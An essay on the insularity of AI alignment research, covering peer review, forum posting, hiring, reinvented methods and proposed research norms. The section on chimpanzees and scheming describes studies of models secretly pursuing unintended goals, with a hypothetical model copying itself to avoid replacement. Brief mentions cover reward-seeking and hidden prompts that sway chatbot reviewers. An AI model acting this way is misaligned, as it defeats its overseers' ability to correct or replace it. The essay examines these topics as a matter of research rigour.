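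In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts that appeared to come from more or less prestigious countries and universities. They found only weak signs of bias. Their experiment did not use famous authors, and an abstract takes much less effort to judge than a paper. According to *The present and future of peer review*, a review of the evidence, biases in peer review depend heavily on the setting, and small ones can accumulate into large disparities.

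On this evidence, forums probably avoid some of academia's bias towards institutions, since posts don't usually list the author's university. But they keep the bias towards famous people, for which the evidence is stronger. A conference that hides names protects a newcomer better, even though reviewers can sometimes guess who wrote a paper. Tomkins and colleagues cite earlier work in which software identified who wrote anonymous papers 40% to 50% of the time, rising to 80% for authors with at least 100 publications. Reviewers are therefore most likely to recognise famous authors and will hardly ever recognise a beginner.

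Luck also matters a great deal. The main conference on neural networks once had some of its papers reviewed twice, separately. Tomkins and colleagues report the conclusion that if the committee had chosen again, it would have accepted only 38% to 64% of the papers it accepted the first time. An outsider whose paper is rejected may therefore get the same paper into the next conference, if she can wait another few months.

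### Who becomes a professor?

Getting an academic job is much harder than getting one paper accepted, and access to jobs is much more unequal. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined records of 295,089 professors at 368 American universities between 2011 and 2020. Nearly 93% had a doctorate. Of those who had earned theirs in the United States, 80% had trained at 20.4% of the universities, and about one in seven had trained at Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin-Madison or Stanford.

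Professors rarely work at a more prestigious university than the one where they trained. In mathematics and computing, only 13% did. Professors who trained at universities that produced few academics were nearly twice as likely to leave the profession in a given year as those who trained at the universities that produced the most.

Wapman and colleagues measured prestige by who hires whose graduates, so some of this hierarchy is built into the method. They compared it with hierarchies produced by shuffling the hires at random, while keeping each university's number of graduates and jobs the same, and the real one was steeper in most fields. But they didn't test what causes the difference. Famous universities may attract better students or train them better, and their names may also help graduates get hired.

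A fair comparison would need the same figures for alignment organisations. Researchers could record where staff at METR, Redwood Research and the companies' safety teams studied, whom they knew before applying, and whether they had posted on the forums. If a fifth of universities supplied 80% of these people too, open posting would have done little to widen recruitment, even if many strangers had posted.

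Anyone can submit a paper to a biology journal, but biologists may still avoid a subject because of who dominates it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) uses evidence from 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. It compares the small research areas in which each had worked with similar areas whose leading scientist had lived.

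After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21%, while papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by about 9%. The outsiders' increase was largest for highly cited papers, at an estimated 38% for those in the top 1%. Most of the growth came from papers that did not cite the star's work.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their power over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. The prospect of challenging someone so prominent seems to have been enough to deter them. After a star's death, though, fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's close collaborators could control funding or publication.

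The economists warned against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences. But if the same thing happens in alignment, making it easier to submit work won't help much, because the journals were already open to these outsiders. A forum could make the problem worse, since a senior figure whom a newcomer contradicts may reply in front of all her readers. But she risks only a few days' work on a post, whereas a biologist who moves into a new area risks years of work and a grant.

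### Cohen's case for peer review

Cohen argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that openness is irrelevant because funders and policymakers mainly need to know which claims to believe. He called peer review at respected venues the best institution yet invented for finding the truth collectively, and said that comments and votes on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum are no substitute.

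His main argument was that when many people want the right answer to a practical question about how to organise something, their conventional answer is more likely to be right than a small group's new one. Almost every academic discipline has adopted peer review, and governments rely on it whenever they can, so he asked why a small community should expect to have found something better. The argument is unusual because it doesn't depend on showing how peer review works.

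Cohen also suggested why forum comments might be less effective. Many commenters aren't experts, and they can't stop a post from appearing, so the author doesn't have to satisfy them. If an argument is still unresolved after six replies, the post stays up and almost nobody reads the exchange. He added that neither he nor his readers knew which of these differences mattered.

Defenders of the forums often say that outside reviewers would not understand their work. Cohen replied that he had published a complete argument that, under certain conditions, advanced AI would probably kill everyone, and that it had passed peer review at a venue backed by a leading AI association. His example shows that the subject alone did not prevent publication, though one success doesn't tell us how reviewers would treat a more speculative post.

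Cohen also considered the objection that if everybody had ignored work without peer review, nobody would have started studying AI risk. He replied that people can investigate a claim without accepting it. He thought researchers should read forum posts, pick out the ideas that would matter a great deal if true, and turn them into papers, and that a president should wait for those papers. He admitted that a president who followed this rule when LessWrong was the main source on AI risk would have made an unfortunate mistake, but he thought it would usually be a good rule.

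The appeal to convention is the weakest part of Cohen's case. Peer review may have spread because it's a tolerable way to share out journal space and jobs, which wouldn't make it the best way to find the truth. He also stretched the term "peer review" to include cases like general relativity, where everyone with enough technical knowledge came to agree that a theory was right. By that definition, a forum could do peer review too, if enough independent experts used it.

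His division of labour is more convincing. A newcomer can publish a rough idea on LessWrong in an evening and see whether anyone is interested. If she wants a minister or a sceptical professor to rely on it, she should send it to people who don't know her and can reject it. Hase and Shen's review showed that the two routes can be combined, since it was an Alignment Forum post about research that academics had mostly published elsewhere.

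### Careers that began with posts

The best argument for open posting is the people who became known through it. Steven Byrnes had a doctorate in physics and was working as a physicist when he started writing about AI safety in his spare time. His posts on how the brain learns, and what this implies for controlling brain-like AI, found an audience on LessWrong. He later got funding to do the work full-time. When Hase complained in 2021, Byrnes was already posting to the Alignment Forum.

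John Wentworth developed his best-known idea, natural abstraction, mostly in LessWrong posts. The hypothesis is that very different minds, including artificial ones, will tend to sort the world into the same high-level concepts, such as trees. He became one of the better-known independent alignment researchers without holding an academic post, and later mentored newcomers through MATS.

In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist posted a simple method for examining GPT-2, called the "logit lens". A language model processes text in a series of layers and turns the last layer's output into a prediction of the next word. The logit lens applies that final step to the earlier layers as well, which shows how the prediction develops from layer to layer. Interpretability researchers adopted the technique and its name, and others later built a refined version called the "tuned lens". They could all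 run the method themselves, so they didn't need to know who nostalgebraist was or where he had studied.

These cases are impressive but support slightly different claims. Byrnes entered alignment without a credential in AI, though he had already shown that he could do scientific research. Wentworth is a better example of someone building a research career outside academia. The logit lens shows that an idea can succeed on its merits, but nostalgebraist already had a following as a blogger.

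People remember those who got into the field by posting because it worked for them. Suppose 500 people post serious alignment research over several years and 15 of them get research jobs. A list of those 15 would make posting look like an excellent way into the field, although only 3% of the people who tried it succeeded. If ten of the 15 had doctorates or contacts that would have got them jobs anyway, posting made the difference for five people, or 1%. A 1% chance could still justify a few months of evening work, but it would be a poor reason to give up a job.

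The other 485 don't write essays about their careers. Some will have stopped posting, unnoticed, after two or three pieces that got no replies. A fair estimate would require finding out what everyone who first posted alignment research in, say, 2021 was doing five years later, and comparing them with similar people who never posted.

Academia has the same problem. Wapman and colleagues counted people who had become professors, so their figures leave out graduates who looked for an academic job and never found one. Someone who fails to become a professor has usually spent longer trying than someone whose posts get no replies, but at least has a doctorate that other employers will recognise.

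### Can a post still lead to a job in 2026?

Newcomers now have more ways into alignment than they did when Byrnes and Wentworth started. Saphra told Transformer that AI safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, so a student no longer has to leave academia or hide her interest to work on it. MATS gives people a mentor without making them spend years on a doctorate.

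According to Transformer, though, MATS is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, which admits about 4% of its applicants. At that rate, a programme with 2,000 applicants would admit 80. If 200 of the applicants would make good researchers, even a committee that made no mistakes would reject 120 of them. Real committees do make mistakes, and with so many plausible candidates, a recommendation from someone the mentor knows could easily decide between two of them.

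A programme can be very selective and still take people without degrees, so the selectivity of MATS doesn't mean it is closed in the way a university department is. To judge how open it is, outsiders would need to know how many of the people it admits have no doctorate, how many came from universities that send few people into the field, and how many had met a mentor before they applied.

A good post may help an applicant stand out because it shows a mentor how she thinks. Such a post is probably worth less than it was in 2020, now that a language model can produce a fluent essay in a minute. A post reporting an experiment should hold its value better, particularly if it includes code the mentor can run. Applicants can also ask people who work on the same problem for comments, which may get them a reader inside an organisation that is hiring.

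Someone with no degree and no contacts can publish alignment research more easily on LessWrong than almost anywhere else. It's much less clear that this can get her a job, because companies and non-profits choose their staff through applications, interviews and people they know. If MATS rejects her, she can post her research the same evening, but to get a job she will still need someone who is hiring to read it.

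## Does insularity harm the research itself?

A field can turn away good people and still do good research, if the people it admits are capable and check one another's work. We therefore can't tell whether insularity makes alignment research worse just from the trouble newcomers have getting in.

The Transformer article argues that insularity harms the research. Safety researchers found academia slow and short of money for large experiments, so they built their own system for training people, funding them and publishing their work. They gained speed but gave up outside scrutiny and the trust that universities had earned over a long time. According to the article, ideas now get too little testing, research gathers around a few topics, and outsiders have reason to doubt the results. Critics have complained that safety researchers reinvent existing methods, share biases nobody corrects, and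 have lost the respect of people whose help they need.

### How closed is the community?

In a 2024 study, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined four settings in which people in AI safety develop and spread ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. Their opening example is a student who gets her motives, career and technical reading from the same community. She joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company to reduce the risks, and keeps up with safety research through the forums.

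That description is believable, but Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth. Physicists also get their friends, jobs and reading from other physicists. The study can't show that AI safety is more closed than physics, or that AI safety research suffers.

People inside the field make the complaint too. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean asked 17 experts what big mistakes the AI safety community had made. Eight said the community was too insular. Two of the eight wanted better relations with researchers in AI ethics, who work on harms such as discrimination by algorithms. Two wanted more contact with academia. Two thought that people trained in mathematics and computing undervalued other disciplines, and two objected to jargon such as "p(doom)", the probability of catastrophe.

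Cotra criticised secrecy, particularly at MIRI, which had withheld results for fear of helping AI developers. She thought secrecy was a sign of poor results, because few people had been able to criticise the work and anyone with impressive results would have been more tempted to share them. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that the insularity was deliberate and that some people wanted to keep out anyone they considered stupid.

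The other nine may have agreed without mentioning it, because McLean reports only what people brought up. But he picked his interviewees partly for their variety of opinion, and nobody from MIRI was available, although several people criticised it. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?* thought the interviewees were culturally close to Open Philanthropy. So these 17 people were friendly critics, but they can't be taken to represent the whole field.

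In the largest study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%.

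These percentages imply that about 47 of every 100 collaborations were between two safety researchers, 36 were between two ethics researchers, and 17 paired one of each. If people had chosen partners regardless of field, about 49 would have been mixed pairs.

Some of the other results are less striking than they look. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network, where a few prolific authors connect everybody. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher were more likely to be connected within five steps (16.9% of pairs) than two ethics researchers were (15.0%). More than half of the 4,564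 authors had used terms from both fields in their papers.

Everyone in this sample publishes at conferences. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and did not study the forums, so they measured a divide between two academic literatures, not whether people on LessWrong ignore academics. Specialists who mostly coauthor with one another may also still do excellent work.

### Old methods under new names

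The most specific charge of reinvention concerns mechanistic interpretability. Language processing academics have their own tradition of studying the inner workings of neural networks. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how a parallel community formed around the word "mechanistic" and finds that people use the word in four ways. In the strictest sense, a mechanistic study must make a causal claim. In a looser sense, any study of a model's internals counts. The word can also refer to a particular cultural movement, or to everyone in interpretability. Two researchers could therefore run the same experiment and describe it differently because they belong to different groups.

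According to Transformer, language-processing researchers complain that eager newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream academic venues and so tend to rediscover existing methods.

A technique now usually called activation patching shows how this can happen. A language model might be more likely to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" than with "he". To find where this tendency arises, a researcher runs the model on "The man said that" and records its internal activity at one point. She then runs the first sentence again, but replaces the activity at that point with the recording. If "he" is now the more likely continuation, that part of the network carries information about gender. She can map where the model stores and uses this information by repeating the process at many points.

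Jesse Vig and colleagues used this approach in 2020 to study gender bias, and called it causal mediation analysis. Other academics called a closely related experiment an "interchange intervention". "Activation patching" became the common name in mechanistic interpretability a few years later. Some of the later papers cited Vig, so this isn't a pure case of reinvention. But a newcomer who learned the technique from a forum post and searched only for its newer name could miss years of work on its pitfalls.

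How much this matters depends on how long it takes to search for earlier work. If a project takes 26 weeks and a thorough search of other fields takes two, the search saves time on average when the chance that somebody has already done the whole project is more than about 8%. The chance could easily be that high for a basic method, but it is probably much lower for a question about a model released last month. Rediscovery also has some value, since two groups that reach the same method independently have some reason to trust it.

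University researchers have also taken up ideas from the forums, such as the logit lens, and the two communities may have grown closer. One reader who commented on the Transformer article said that most MATS scholars now publish at a major conference, where a reviewer may recognise an old method. Another reader, familiar with the field's training programmes, called the article's criticism "a few years out of date". Neither gave figures. If they are right, newer work should repeat less of the old, which would support the critics' recommendation of academic contact.

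### Chimpanzees and scheming

Shared bias could do more damage than reinvention, because a duplicated result may still be true. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language.

Early ape-language researchers taught chimpanzees signs and reported remarkable conversations. Washoe, the most famous chimpanzee, signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers thought she might have invented a name for it, but she could have been pointing out some water and then a bird. Herbert Terrace began his project hoping to show that a chimpanzee could make sentences. When he later studied video recordings, he found that his chimpanzee, Nim, had mostly copied signs the trainers had just made. The early researchers cared about their animals and wanted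 the project to succeed, which made the generous interpretation easy to accept.

Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in the work on scheming. They thought researchers relied too much on anecdotes and too little on controlled comparisons, lacked a clear theory of what scheming is, and described models in words that assumed human motives. They also blamed the community, writing in a passage that Transformer quotes that concerned researchers may be "naturally prone to over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours", and that most of the claims come from a small, tight-knit set of overlapping authors.

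Suppose testers tell a model that they are about to replace it, and it tries to copy itself to another computer in 10 of 100 trials. Before interpreting this as self-preservation, the testers should run a control in which they repeat the trials without mentioning a replacement. If the model still tries to copy itself in 9 of 100, the threat explains very little, and the testers should look for another cause, such as the wording of the task.

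Controls matter when researchers say how often models deceive or why, but one clear, well-recorded case is enough to show that a model can deceive its testers, just as one real sentence from Nim would have been enough to show that he could form one. The criticism is therefore strongest against papers that show a model can deceive and then imply something about how often or why it does. It also leaves open whether scheming is a serious danger, since biased researchers may be right. Sigal Samuel, who covered the paper for Vox, wrote that its authors wanted more rigour because they took the risk seriously. Several of them worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, so the warning came from inside the wider field.

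Some of McLean's interviewees described how such a bias might spread. Four said people in AI safety did not think for themselves enough. Turner complained of "hero worship" towards a few leaders, and Ole Jorgensen suspected many people were deferring without realising it. Nine of the 17 thought the movement had relied too heavily on certain theoretical arguments, mainly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

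Turner gave a technical example. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned against aligning an advanced AI with reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behaviour followed by a reward, because he thought it would teach the AI to pursue the reward itself. Turner replied that some systems might do this, but that it was "entirely mistaken" to treat it as an inherent property of the method. If Turner is right, people who accepted Bostrom's argument ruled out a useful tool without testing it.

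Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had worked at MIRI, defended the older theoretical work. He said theory was the best anyone could do at the time because there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. A commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, McLean's post about these criticisms, only partly accepted this. The commenter cited work by researchers at FAR AI, a non-profit, who had trained an attacker to beat a superhuman Go program by exploiting its blind spots. Somebody could have done this, the commenter pointed out, soon after a strong open-source Go program, Leela Zero, appeared in 2017. The field's preference for theory may have delayed that experiment by several years, though nobody can say how much an earlier result would have changed.

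### What academics think of the forums

Krueger has explained on LessWrong why many machine learning researchers don't respect the site. He said it had endorsed arguments that were "basically just wrong" because they rested on unstated assumptions, for example that AIs will be rational agents. According to him, academics saw this and decided that people on LessWrong were at the peak of "mount stupid", the point in a popular account of the Dunning-Kruger effect where beginners know very little but are most confident.

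Krueger thought many of the arguments contained important intuitions that researchers could rescue by stating them formally. In his view, it is hard to be really clear about AI without definitions and proofs, or properly described and interpreted experiments. Another user answered that plenty of good writing in other fields is clear without either. A third saw nothing wrong with people sketching an idea together before formalising it, so long as they knew it was a sketch. This user would rather improve the site's reasoning before worrying about looking foolish.

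Posting a rough version first is a sensible way to develop an idea, but outsiders see that version too. A professor who reads a confident post with a hidden assumption may never read the better one that follows. Losing her affects the research as well as its reputation, because she might have spotted the next hidden assumption.

The public may react the same way. Transformer notes that most Americans trust scientists to act in the public interest, and that peer review, credentials and years of training help earn this trust. Safety researchers who do without them have to earn it some other way. The problem is worse at companies, which can apply different standards to different conclusions. A former OpenAI researcher told the magazine that it was much easier to get a claim about the benefits of AI approved than one about its drawbacks.

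### Is it worth writing the paper?

Krueger's post *Publish or perish* (2023) argued that when safety researchers avoid academic venues, strangers with useful expertise never find their work. He suggested that funders should pay only for research written up so that outsiders could use it. He also offered the cynical thought that a researcher who doesn't publish creates a "moat", because anyone interested in the topic has to talk to her and nobody more skilled comes along to show that her work is wrong or out of date.

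Several readers rejected this. One pointed out that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, whereas many journals charge for access and use a more cryptic style. Another thought that posting on LessWrong made ideas easier to steal, because the author would get fewer citations and less recognition. This reader suggested two simpler explanations. Either papers really aren't worth the effort, or people exaggerate the effort because formatting and review are boring. Krueger replied that he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives. People could create a moat without meaning to, he said, and more competition would give them a reason to write more clearly.

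The best objection to formal publication was the time it takes. A researcher who worked partly on neuroscience thought that, for some people and projects, getting results into a machine learning conference would cut their useful work by half or more, especially if it changed what they chose to study. He had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work, but was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent that time writing for journals. When he read a paper closely and contacted its author, he sometimes learned that no one else outside the author's circle had read it closely except the referees.

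Another commenter answered that he was unusually energetic and already had a doctorate, which most newcomers lack. This commenter also thought that authors who consider only what they themselves gain or lose will publish too little, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Researchers can also easily believe they are making progress when reviewers would "quickly" dismiss their work as a duplicate of something the researchers had never heard of.

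Both commenters had a point. An established researcher who seeks out specialists can do without a journal, but someone in her first year can't know what she has missed. The second commenter had turned two sets of forum discussions into papers, one of them on Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Both sets needed a lot of rewriting, and he thought the effort clearly worthwhile.

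### How good are the reviewers?

Sending work to a conference helps only if a reviewer reads it properly. Reviewing is compulsory, difficult and unpaid, and Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT. The International Conference on Machine Learning condemned the practice and also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to win favourable reviews from chatbots. Conference review also involves delays, luck and bias towards famous names, so acceptance is a modest guarantee of quality. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR AI, said that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference begins.

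Public comment can work better. When Krueger mentioned "mount stupid", a reader pointed out that the Dunning-Kruger study didn't claim to find such a peak and was probably too small to detect one, and Krueger thanked the reader. A commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* wrote that Yudkowsky had raised the possibility of "nuking" data centres. Someone objected that Yudkowsky had written about conventional airstrikes to enforce a treaty, even at the risk of nuclear war, and the commenter changed the word to "bombing". The objector had also said that all law ultimately rests on violence, and a third person corrected this by pointing out that most treaties rely on sanctions, reputation and diplomatic pressure.

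A well-read person could check each of these mistakes in a few minutes. Catching harder errors takes someone with the right knowledge and a few free days, and comment threads don't reliably attract such a person. Readers discussed CIRL in more than 100 posts without clearing up what Hadfield-Menell had meant by it. An editor can at least ask a specialist to read a paper, and the author must respond to the review before the paper is published.

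The commenter who brought up the Go experiment thought that journals had rejected some good ideas, such as those in a paper on decision theory, but that preparing work for journals often improved it. Authors have to supply experiments as well as theory, or explain a result in terms that other people understand. The commenter had not really understood how research worked until they went to a machine learning conference. They also described AI safety as shaped by something like a "trauma response" to 20 years of being ignored by the scientific establishment. That history may explain why the field got used to working alone, but it is a poor reason to continue now that computer science departments want to work on the subject.

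One reader of the Transformer article defended insularity as necessary for excellence in any fast-moving field, and compared the achievements of Newton and Einstein with those of modern academics. But other physicists checked Newton's and Einstein's claims. Another reader, who runs an AI safety programme, agreed with the article and said that people in the field had a start-up mentality and did not spend enough time checking their reasoning and assumptions.

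### Making someone else check

The most detailed proposal for fixing this is Navaie's (2026) *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Most AI researchers want to show that a system can do something, and a high average score is good evidence of that. But alignment researchers often need to show that a system will not do something, even rarely or under attack. If a model behaves well in 999 of 1,000 tests, the one failure may be the only result that matters. Navaie therefore recommends stricter rules, with eight principles, each scored 0, 1 or 2.

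Under these rules, researchers would register their plans in advance, publish failures as well as successes, and release their code and data. They would also arrange at least one independent, hostile attempt to replicate any major safety claim, and publish the critics' reports beside the paper. A group with dangerous results could still withhold some of them, but it would have to list what it was withholding, give its reasons, explain how others could get access, and say when it would reconsider. This would address much of Cotra's complaint about secrecy.

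As a first test of whether the field needs this, Navaie looked for five good practices in ten alignment papers:

| Practice | Papers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Tested the worst case or deliberate attacks | 4 |
| Met the standard for openness | 1 |
| Cited independent verification of the main claim | 0 |
| Discussed remaining risks or limitations in substance | 9 |
| Met the standard for complete reporting | 1 |

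The zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Papers normally come out before anybody has tried to replicate them, so they can rarely cite a replication. It would be fairer to count replications published in the following two or three years. Navaie also coded all ten papers alone, and did not compare them with papers from other parts of machine learning, where replication is uncommon too. A larger study with a second coder is under way. In a separate check on eight papers, raters using the scoring system agreed well with one another, which shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but not that papers with high scores are more often right.

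The requirement for a hostile replication is still the most useful part of the proposal, provided the replicators come from outside alignment research. If each checker has a 50% chance of finding a flaw, at least one of two checkers with unrelated training will find it 75% of the time, but two who learned the subject from the same posts may do little better than one. For the work on scheming, a psychologist who studies animals might be a better second checker than another alignment researcher.

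Someone has to fund these checks, though, and a laboratory that funds challenges to its own results will publish more slowly than its rivals and may look less successful. Navaie recognises this as a coordination problem. Funders could solve part of it by setting aside money for replication when they award a grant, since a grantee can't easily object to a condition that applies to everyone.

The forum community has tried reviewing its own research. In 2021 Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret set out to review Alignment Forum posts in depth, partly to learn what a good review of such unusual research would look like, but they published only a few reviews. LessWrong's annual review has lasted longer. Users nominate, criticise and vote on posts that are at least a year old, by which time some predictions have failed and some ideas have proved useful. This delay is an advantage over conference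 review. But the reviewers are mostly the same people who read the posts the first time, and nobody has to consult an outside specialist.

A commenter on *Publish or perish* suggested an easier way to reach outsiders. An author can post a paper on arXiv and submit it to a journal at the same time, then read the reviews before deciding whether the rest of the process is worth the effort. She gets criticism from strangers without waiting for their approval, although unpaid reviewers may resent it if many authors take their comments and withdraw.
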